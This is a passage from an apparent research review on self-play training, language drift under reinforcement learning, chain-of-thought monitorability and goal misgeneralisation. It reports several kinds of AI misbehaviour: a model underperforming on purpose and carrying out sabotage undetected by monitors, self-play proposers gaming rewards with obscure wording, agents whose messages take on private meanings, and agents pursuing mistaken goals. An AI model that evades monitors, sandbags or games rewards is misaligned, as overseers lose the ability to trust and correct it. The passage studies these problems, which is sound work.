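| Teach something unrelated | (0, 2) | 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeat something already mastered | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Supply random bytes | (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.02 | 0.02 |
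| Undo recent learning | (−2, 0) | −2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 = −1.2 | 1.2 |

Random bytes score badly because their effects on the parameters do not add up in any consistent direction over many rounds. The last row follows from taking the absolute value, which makes a program that would push the learner backwards as valuable as one that would push it forwards. Without the absolute value, results were slightly better on English and C code but worse on most other data.

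The weights in P are larger for parameters whose gradients have usually been small. If the second parameter had a weight of 4, the unrelated program would earn 0.8 instead of 0.2.

Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several on small models. Rewarding the actual drop in error after each training step did worse on every kind of data they tried, and some of those runs became unstable. *CompassPlay* uses a similar reward that compares only the directions of the gradients. In single runs on coding self-play, that version beat the plain inner product by 2.3 points on coding tests and 3.0 on mathematics, so it is unclear which formula is better in general.

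### Transfer to text, images, audio and DNA

The table gives the prediction error, in bits per byte, of learners with one million parameters. Each figure is based on the combined predictions of four learners. For the middle column, the software gave each program the reward that another program in the same round had earned.

| Test data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
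|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Self-play did much better than random programs in the same language, so it matters which programs the learner trains on. More surprisingly, shuffled rewards gave about three-quarters of the improvement on English, even though each reward belonged to the wrong program. On photographs they gave little more than a third. Cowsik and colleagues reasonably take the gap between the last two columns as proof that correct rewards matter, but they do not explain why the wrong ones helped so much. The shuffled version still trained a generator on programs from its own pool, and that alone may have moved it away from the useless programs that random sampling mostly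 produces.

A predictor can reach a low error without knowledge of the subject. The DNA file uses eight symbols, the four bases in capitals and in lower case, with lower case usually marking repetitive stretches. A predictor that used only the alphabet would need 3 bits per symbol. If it also predicted that each letter would have the same case as the one before, it would need little more than 2, since choosing among four equally likely bases takes 2 bits. The learner's 2.29 bits per symbol could come entirely from predicting runs of upper and lower case.

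The researchers then trained larger models for longer and found that errors fell along a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the error, C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that the error approaches, and A and α are fitted constants. Self-play had an α of 0.123 for English, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. Self-play also had a higher α than direct training for images and audio, but a lower one for C code and formal mathematics. These comparisons cover only how quickly the error approaches its floor, and the floor itself is higher for a model that has never trained on the data in question.

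Cowsik and colleagues explain the curve by separating two things that a model learns from ordinary data. Universal structure includes patterns such as copying, nesting and recursion, which turn up in many kinds of data. Contingent information covers the facts and symbols of a particular world, such as the spelling of "giraffe". They write the error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information, D_u is the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play adds only to D_u, so the term with D_c never shrinks. If D_u grows as a power of training time, the last term falls in the way they observed. This fits the data, but the team did not measure D_u and D_c separately, so it remains an interpretation.

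They also compared self-play with text from random grammars, a method people designed to imitate the nested structure of language. The grammars worked better for English and code, while self-play worked much better for images, music and speech.

### Learning from examples without further training

Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The team gave their learner six such tasks. For addition, the input might be

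0, 3, 5, 8, 0, 10, 7, 17, 0, 20, 4

where each 0 starts a new example and the next byte should be 24. The learner was almost always right at reversing strings, looking up values in a dictionary and following a stack of stored items, once it had enough examples. It also learned to add and to find the largest or smallest number. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on random grammars were good only at dictionary lookup.

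On the addition task, the ability develops in stages. With no examples, the learner predicts bytes that are common in general. After a few, it copies earlier numbers, and when that fails, it spreads its predictions widely. By about four examples it gets the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by about eight it gets the first four as well.

Self-play also sped up later training. When the team trained a learner with 24.4 million parameters on audio clips, it needed 320 million bytes to level off starting from a self-play checkpoint and 496 million starting from random numbers. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end of training, most of the difference in error had disappeared. These figures also exclude the data used for self-play, which had a budget of 34 billion bytes, about 100 times the two savings combined. The team regard self-play as a one-time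 step, since many later training runs can start from the same checkpoint.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, while the models in the theorem-proving experiments had 7 billion, almost 300 times as many. The team chose learning rates and similar settings by checking errors on the English and DNA test data, so those two results are not fully independent tests. But no model trained on natural data during self-play, and the team did not use the images, music or speech to choose the settings.

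### What a person can read in the programs

Anyone can run one of these programs and see which bytes the learner ought to predict, apart from the random ones. In that respect the learner's task is highly legible. It takes longer to see how a program works. Another one that the generator found is

```
,[[.C>.C>]
```

where `C` is a shorthand instruction that clears the current cell and adds its value to each of the next two. The comma reads a random byte, which might be 1. The loop then prints the current cell, shares its value with the next two cells and moves one step right. Each cell from the third onwards therefore holds the sum of the two before it, and the program prints 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the Fibonacci numbers. One of the opening brackets has no partner and does nothing. A programmer could work this out in a few minutes, but the generator wrote 1,024 new programs in every round.

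The generator's reward is much less readable than the learner's task. A learnability reward depends on the solver's success rate, which people can observe, but this reward depends on the value of every parameter in the learner halfway through the run and on the optimiser's record of past gradients. Although software can calculate the reward for any program, the same program may earn a lot in round 300 and almost nothing in round 3,000. A high score means that the program fits the learner's recent direction of change, and nobody can tell from the score whether the learner has been improving at counting, copying or something with no name.

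Gradient-based rewards can be less opaque than this. In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* took its reference direction from worked solutions to 32 problems from MATH, a human-written collection of mathematics problems. A reader still could not have predicted the reward for a particular task, but could have read the 32 problems to learn what the reward was meant to improve. In zero-data pretraining, the reference is the learner's own history, and reading it would mean interpreting changes in millions of parameters.

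Cowsik and colleagues found some recognisable content in the curriculum. They searched the outputs for five families of number sequences and recorded when each first appeared. For comparison, they drew 164 million programs at random.

| Family | Example of output | First seen in self-play | Found among random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Round 0 | 1,526 times |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | By round 256 | Never |
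| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | By round 512 | Never |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | By round 512 | Never |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | By round 512 | Never |

The team saved the self-play programs only once every 256 rounds, so the sequences may have appeared earlier than the table shows. They estimate that random sampling, at 1,024 programs a round, would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of the last four families.

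These finds are striking, but each search used a formula that mathematicians had already named, so a useful pattern without a name would have gone unnoticed. The team report when each family first appeared, but not how much of the curriculum it made up. They also have not shown that the sequences caused the improvement on natural data, and suggest testing this by changing the curriculum or examining the learner's internal circuits.

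They also measured the curriculum as a whole, by training new learners on programs from longer and longer stretches of the generator's history. Programs from longer stretches contained more learnable information, measured by epiplexity, which had fallen back in the ninth round of Absolute Zero. Learners trained on them also had lower error on text, audio and images. So people can tell that the curriculum was improving without being able to say what was in most of it.

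### Self-play after pretraining

Later stages of training start from a model that already understands language. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one of the smaller examples of self-play at these stages, trained models to call software tools, for instance to book a flight with the correct date and cabin class. The generator writes a request in English, a menu of tools and the correct call. A program checks that the tool is on the menu and that the values in the call also appear in the request. The generator's reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time.

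A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score across five tests rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The same model scored between 43.6% and 46.1% when Acikgoz and colleagues trained it on one of four curated datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. A 3-billion-parameter model gained much less, from 44.0% to 48.5%. The models had already been pretrained and taught to follow instructions, although the researchers describe the method as learning from scratch with no data.

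They also used self-play as a middle stage, followed by training on a curated collection. With one round of self-play, this beat training on the collection alone, and the advantage grew over three rounds. Smaller models tended to stop improving after about the third round, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five. Keeping separate parameters for the two roles was important, as the average score was 47.8% with separate parameters and 30.4% with a shared set. Absolute Zero, however, had worked with a shared model on its coding puzzles.

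Other groups have applied the method to different kinds of work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SSR, a system in which one model alternates between inserting bugs into software and fixing them. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write open-ended tasks, such as creative writing and answering health questions, along with the marking criteria for each. The model improved whether or not it had already learned to follow instructions.

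### Long tasks in Explorer-Zero

Explorer-Zero has taken self-play furthest towards the many-step tasks that people want agents to do. Its proposer carries out each task before setting it. On AppWorld, the 30-billion-parameter model completed 29% of test tasks when the proposer wrote its training tasks from a description alone, and 46% when the proposer carried them out first. Adding rewards for subtasks raised this to 60%.

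Subtasks help most when the solver keeps failing, because the solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, and each has a 90% chance of completing no subtask and a 10% chance of completing one, the chance that all 16 earn the same reward is 0.9^16 + 0.1^16, or about 19%. Liu and colleagues found that the share of attempts earning nothing ended near 22% with subtasks and 39% without them. The benefit was concentrated on the most complicated tasks.

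The tasks changed over training. An early one was to add a weekly mental health check-in to a to-do list, and a later one was to create a playlist with a given title and add four named songs. Between the first and last stretches of training, the average number of links where one step used information from an earlier step roughly doubled. But the proposer used slightly fewer functions per task, and the share of tasks involving more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, even though its instructions described two-app tasks as the most valuable kind.

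Because these tasks are in English, people can notice when one is unwise. In one published example, the proposer emptied a simulated user's Amazon cart and created a reminder to review expensive purchases, then set these actions as a task. A reader can see that the task rewards an agent for deleting everything in the cart. The gate would still accept it. Liu and colleagues note that their checks measure whether an agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

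Self-play alone did not match training on human-written tasks in any of the three environments, but it made a good starting point for that training:

| Environment and model size | Self-play only | Human tasks only | Self-play, then human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld, 30 billion | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

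The largest gain was in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator for science experiments. Agents in the last column had 200 steps of self-play before 150 steps on human tasks, so part of their advantage may come from longer training. The method also needs an environment that software can reset and compare with a saved copy. That is possible in a simulator, but generally not on the live web.

### How much of training self-play has covered

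| Stage | Study | Starting point | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Cowsik and colleagues | Random parameters | Under 25 million parameters |
| Tool use, before supervised training | Acikgoz and colleagues | Model that follows instructions | 3 billion |
| Coding puzzles | Zhao and colleagues | Pretrained model | 14 billion |
| Long tasks, before training on human tasks | Liu and colleagues | Model that follows instructions | 30 billion |

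Researchers have therefore shown that self-made tasks can contribute at every main stage of training, but the evidence for pretraining comes from models about a thousand times smaller than the largest one in the table. It is an open question whether any laboratory has used self-play to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), and these experiments can't answer it because they used small and openly available models.

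None of these runs covers all the stages. The longest cover two, and in each case the second stage uses data from outside the loop: natural text, images or audio after pretraining, a curated collection after tool use, and human-written tasks after Explorer-Zero. Yang and colleagues rank training methods on five levels by how much people still have to supply while the model learns. At the top level, which they describe as idealised, the model, its rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

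Running the stages one after another would not be enough to connect them. The learner from zero-data pretraining has never trained on English, so it could not understand a request to make a playlist, and a proposer built from it could not write one. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from contact with that world, and present self-play as an addition to natural data. The later systems write tasks people can read because their models learned English from human text before self-play began.

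## How reinforcement learning makes language harder to read

Explorer-Zero's proposer writes its tasks in English because its model learned English before self-play began, but much longer training might change that. In language drift, a model's text moves away from ordinary human usage during reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly studied this in messages between agents and in the reasoning that models write before answering, so its relevance to self-set tasks has to be inferred.

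### Codes that agents invent

Agents that start with no human text can invent their own working code for communication. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) describes simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting a particular partner to go to the red landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. At every step, an agent could send one of 20 symbols, none of which had any meaning at the start. In test environments, the average reward was −0.39 with symbols and −0.92 without them.

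The agents came to use separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and one another. They typically sent the symbol for "go to" first, which let the listener start moving before it received the destination. Mordatch and Abbeel worked out the meanings by watching what the agents did, and gave the symbols English labels such as GOTO. They could do this by hand because the vocabulary was tiny and a penalty discouraged the agents from using more symbols than necessary.

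### Fluent sentences with private meanings

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that agents pretrained to produce natural language could still move radically away from it when the reward measured only success at a task.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people could still understand such agents. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one to a listener. Both earned a reward if the listener picked the right scene. Several speakers trained alongside a listener, and then people took the listener's place. Some speakers trained with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model's word probabilities move away from those it started with. The table gives the share of correct choices on difficult pairs, where guessing would score 0.50.

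| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Writes English captions, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Writes captions, then trains on the reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Learns to choose among captions from a frozen model | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The speaker with the best training score was useless to people. Reward training also made the captioning speaker less useful to people than before. One of its messages was "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. The KL penalty restored most of the grammar but only about half of the lost success with people.

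Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways language can drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently than a person would.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when every sentence is fluent and true. The researchers let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When training also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, success with the training partner rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while success with people fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In one test the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. The agents had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the scenes, perhaps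 a yellow hat or a darker picture, but the researchers could not tell which.

### A measure of drift

After pretraining, developers can train a language model on problems with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). The model writes its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then an answer. The reward depends only on the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines how this training affects the reasoning.

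They define drift as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(text) × ln[P(text) / π(text)]

P is the probability that a person would write a given piece of reasoning and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum is over every possible text. Nobody can calculate P for real language, so the formula is useful for proofs, but the formula is easy to calculate for a choice between two words. Suppose that at some point in a solution, people write "total" 80% of the time and "sum" 20% of the time.

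| Model's probability of "total" | Model's probability of "sum" | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite |

In the second row, for example, the drift is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. The drift grows without limit as the model stops using a word that people use. This happens even if the model always writes the more common word, as in the last row.

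### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They imagine a model that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They then mix it with the starting model in any proportion. The mixture never earns less reward than the starting model, so training on the reward alone could lead to it. If 99% of the output comes from the imagined model, drift rises by about 4.6, and at 99.99% it rises by about 9.2. The reward therefore would not stop such a change, though the proof does not establish that training tends to cause one.

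Their second theorem shows that drift has a finite upper limit in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate worked solutions. A model that drifted away from human language would give less probability to the solutions in the dataset, which would raise its training error. The limit may still be large, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular RLVR run.

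The third theorem is the most worrying for anyone who wants readable objectives. According to the theorem, raising any limit on a model's drift far enough increases the highest reward the model can earn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that restricting drift always restricts reward, and that it may be impossible to make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks.

### Does readability have to cost reward?

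The proof of the third theorem relies on the model with the highest reward giving the best answer every time. This model assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite even if its wording is not strange.

By this measure, an accurate and readable model can drift further than one that sometimes writes gibberish. Suppose that when people are asked for 7 × 8, they answer 56 in 90% of cases and 54 in the other 10%. A model that explains each answer exactly as people do but answers 56 in 99% of cases has a drift of 0.14. If it improves to 99.9%, its drift rises to 0.37, even though it differs from people only in making fewer mistakes. A model that copies people perfectly nine times out of ten and writes gibberish the tenth time has a drift of only about 0.11, because the formula weights each text by how often people write it, and people almost never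 write the gibberish.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can lie wholly in the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They say that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that kept to typical human reasoning would have to follow a faulty argument with a correct answer, so the words of the argument could no longer have their usual meaning. But the model could instead write a correct argument that only a few people would produce. The first proof of a difficult theorem, for example, is improbable under P because few people could have written it, yet many mathematicians can follow it.

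The theorem also does not establish how much reward is lost under a given limit. In the multiplication example, the last 0.9 percentage points of accuracy add 0.22 to the drift, and a developer might be willing to give them up. Sullivan and Koller note that the loss probably depends on the task and that they have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

There is some evidence that making a model's reasoning more readable can lower its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller add that switching languages may not be drift, since bilingual people do it too.

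In older experiments on communication between agents, by contrast, keeping the language human helped the agents do their job. Lee and colleagues treated translation as a game between agents and added two constraints, one that favoured probable English and one that tied words to images. Of the versions they tried, the agents communicated best with both constraints. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes a method that starts from a model trained on human data and alternates between training on the task and imitation learning. It outperformed standard baselines at both preserving grammar and completing the task. However, the agents in these experiments were small, and human language was already well suited to their tasks. A model that has to solve problems no person has solved may gain more from departing from human language.

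### Three small models and a set of school problems

Sullivan and Koller tested their other claims on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They suspected that a model's language drifts when it has to find new behaviour, because new wording can arise along with that behaviour. They expected little drift in a model that can already solve the problems, because it only has to use an existing habit more often.

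They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 runs in all. Before training, the models had not learned to stop after answering, so they went on to generate more questions, and the software marked only the last answer. The researchers therefore also counted cases where the first of several answers was correct.

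| Model | Last answer correct, before | First answer correct but more followed, before | After RLVR | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 6% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 1% | 2% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 20% | 41% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before RLVR, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of them and had to learn something new.

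To measure legibility, the researchers cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other language models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed which answer the reasoning would reach. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers then compared RLVR with supervised training across all the cut-off points. A negative number in the next table means the three models guessed less accurately from the RLVR model's reasoning.

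| Model | Difference with outside readers | Difference with readers from sister runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.56 |

As predicted, RLVR reasoning was less legible for Llama and Gemma, and about equally legible for Qwen. The pattern was the same among versions with similar accuracy.

In the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. Llama's RLVR runs understood one another's reasoning less well than its supervised runs did, though they should have understood it well if RLVR had pushed them all towards the same new style. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that each run drifts in its own direction, so even a model with the same training might not be a reliable monitor. Qwen's RLVR runs, however, understood one another much better than its supervised runs did.

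These results fit the hypothesis but are limited evidence for it. The link between new behaviour and drift comes from two models that drifted and one that did not, and Qwen also differed from the others in size, pretraining and ability. The researchers compared models trained with reinforcement learning to models given supervised training on solutions written for people, which may have made the supervised models unusually clear. They did not measure the legibility of the untrained models, so the result could partly reflect an improvement under supervised training.

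The readers were also small language models, and a person could follow the published examples with little trouble. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The RLVR version of Llama writes that "the cost of the dog is $100" before correctly concluding that the grooming costs $70. In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" when it should have subtracted 2 from 25. The first might be a shift in meaning and the second is an arithmetic mistake, but either could make the reasoning harder for a reader to predict. Sullivan and Koller say that their models drift less than some of the most capable ones.

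### Illegible reasoning in large models

Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Readers cannot tell what these lines contributed to the task. Individual fragments do not show how common such text is or whether it helps the model.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to answer both questions. According to Sullivan and Koller, the paper found stretches of apparent nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them made the models perform considerably worse. This suggested that the models could use text that people couldn't read.

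Part of that evidence has since weakened. Jose ran DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, through a company that hosts it. In the LessWrong post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher repeated the experiment using Jose's code but a different host. Both researchers asked the model 100 difficult science questions three times each and had GPT-4o rate how illegible its reasoning was.

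| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility rating | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses rated 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |

Of the 60 most illegible responses from the original host, 42 were wrong. On questions where that host's responses had an average illegibility score of 7 or higher, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. The original host was most likely running a damaged copy of the model, which would mean that much of the gibberish came from a technical fault rather than training.

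Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that models still seemed to get some use out of the illegible text, which could help a model even if clear reasoning would have helped it more. He was less sure whether the results for Qwen models depended on the host. The paper is therefore a reason to investigate, but not a reliable estimate of how often large models write illegible reasoning.

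When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

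Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid a second message inside ordinary text. OpenAI also said that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

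OpenAI's results show that readable text from a highly capable model can become less informative. A chain of thought can be in perfect English and still leave out the one fact an overseer needs. The results are poor evidence of language drift because they don't show that Astra's wording was hard to read.

### From reasoning to self-set tasks

Applying what is known about a model's reasoning to the tasks a proposer writes requires an inference, because the two texts have different readers. Reasoning only has to help the model that wrote it reach an answer, while a task has to make sense to the solver. If it doesn't, the solver will always fail and the proposer will earn nothing under a learnability reward. But that reward doesn't require a person to understand the task, so private shorthand can earn as much as plain English.

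In Explorer-Zero, the reward depends on a saved state that the solver never sees. If the proposer repeatedly wrote "tidy the to-do list" for tasks in which it deletes the finished items and marks the rest as urgent, the solver could learn that "tidy" means this. A person would read an ordinary sentence and predict the wrong outcome. The closest experimental parallel is "Mike has a hat", which also led people to predict the wrong outcome after the speaker had trained alongside its listener. Liu and colleagues do not report such a case in Explorer-Zero.

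The parallel is imperfect because the speaker and listener both received more reward whenever they understood each other. A proposer with a learnability reward gains from better understanding only while the solver is failing too often. Absolute Zero may be an example, since the proposer's comments seemed to make some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. Once the solver succeeds nearly every time, the proposer gains from making tasks harder, which it can do with obscure wording. For example, if the solver can always add a named song to a playlist, the proposer could raise its reward by garbling the title until the solver guesses correctly half the time, even though the underlying task is no harder.

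*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing incentives rather than measuring language drift. A proposer can earn the highest possible reward by finding a question that the solver gets right at exactly the ideal rate, whatever the solver does. If the ideal rate were one half, a question about a hidden coin toss would do this, and the proposer would have no reason to write anything more useful. The paper also argues that models in long self-play without human language or interaction would not plausibly keep to ordinary language, even if they were first trained on human text. It recommends stopping self-play before the models fully exploit the rules.

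### What keeps the wording human

The proposer and solver usually start from the same pretrained model, or from two models trained on much the same human text, so both already know English. To replace it, the proposer would have to happen on a different phrasing that earned more reward, and the solver would have to learn it. Sullivan and Koller also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Drift away from English is therefore more likely in long runs on unfamiliar tasks than in the few rounds that most self-play systems complete.

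Developers can add a KL penalty, which *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) says also prevents the proposer in its system, rewarded more when the solver does worse, from writing meaningless adversarial sequences. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports a more limited test of a KL penalty's effect, using a Qwen model trained with a length penalty on every token, which favours shorter wording. Of four constructions far removed from those in training, only the genitive (as in "the dog's owner" instead of "the owner of the dog") shifted with the length penalty, and only when there was no KL penalty.

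A KL penalty compares word probabilities, not what the solver takes the words to mean. If the proposer writes "tidy the to-do list" as often as the starting model would, the penalty is zero no matter how much the solver's interpretation of the phrase has changed. The experiment with human-written captions shows that this can happen even when the speaker cannot write anything unusual.

Another option is to reward clear tasks, as the Stanford team did for theorems with its Guide. *RISE* (2026), a self-play method for models that answer questions about images, combines a score for each question's semantic validity with scores for covering varied skills and for difficulty. The difficulty score is min(c, 1 − c), where c is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. If six of ten attempts agree, the score is 0.4. A meaningless question might split the attempts just as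 evenly, but it should score lower on validity. The validity score protects human readers only to the extent that it matches their own judgement.

Many systems do not penalise text that humans cannot read. In G-Zero, Huang and colleagues give a malformed proposal a score of −1 and penalise length and repetition, but they add no penalty if the proposer writes a hint that only the solver could follow.

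No published study appears to have tracked whether people understand a proposer's tasks less well as training goes on. The Stanford team came closest by counting the long chains of "or" in their proposer's theorems, which shows that the form of proposed tasks can change a great deal. But Lean fixes what each theorem means, so the proposer and solver could not agree on a different meaning. For tasks in English, the evidence is a handful of published examples. Explorer-Zero's playlist task, from late in training, still looks like an ordinary request, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the solver interprets it as the reader does.

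## Finding out which goal a trained agent has learned

Even if a solver interprets every task exactly as a person would, it may have learned a different goal that coincided with success in training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than its training objective.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The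 agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward was easy to read and contained no mistake, but another goal would have earned exactly the same rewards on every training level.

| Level | What the agent does | Reward for getting the coin | Reward for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, coin at the end | Reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
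| Training, coin at the end | Dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test, coin halfway | Jumps over the coin and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |
| Test, coin halfway | Takes the coin, which ends the level | 10 | 0 |

The training algorithm receives only these reward values. If the engineers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end, every reward in training would have been the same, and the same random choices would have produced an identical agent. The reward therefore cannot determine which of the two goals the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect that to depend on which goal is easier for the network to learn. This may be a simpler goal than the intended one, or one that the agent achieves more often along the way.

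Watching the agent on training levels has the same limitation. The researchers express the inference from behaviour to goal as a form of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an observer initially considers the coin and the end of the level equally likely to be the agent's goal. Success on a training level is equally probable under either goal, so even a million successful runs would leave the odds at 50:50. The agent then jumps over a coin placed halfway through a level. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 1% of the time and an end-seeking agent 50% of the time, the probability that the agent is end-seeking rises to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.01), or 98%. But this calculation can only compare goals that someone has listed, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw up a useful list with sensible starting probabilities.

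The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, so a further test used a wall that it could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore produced two different mistaken goals, moving right in the part that chooses actions and reaching the wall in the critic.

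Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had partly learned to seek coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. An agent that ignored the coin but still ran into it in 55% of those levels would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points, compared with 10 for one that always got it (leaving aside deaths). A difference of less than 1% in reward was therefore enough to help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level produced an agent that could also find them elsewhere.

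Self-play might supply this variety on its own. If a proposer could place the coin, a learnability reward of p(1 − p) would be about 0.24 for positions where the solver succeeds 59% of the time, and close to zero at the far right, where it nearly always succeeds. But a proposer can also create misleading patterns, as Alice did by favouring one direction for the swimming worm. If the goals are latent, researchers might not be able to see what all the training tasks have in common, and so would not know what to vary.

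### Two goals in a maze network

When testers can't guess the right situation to try, they can examine the network itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

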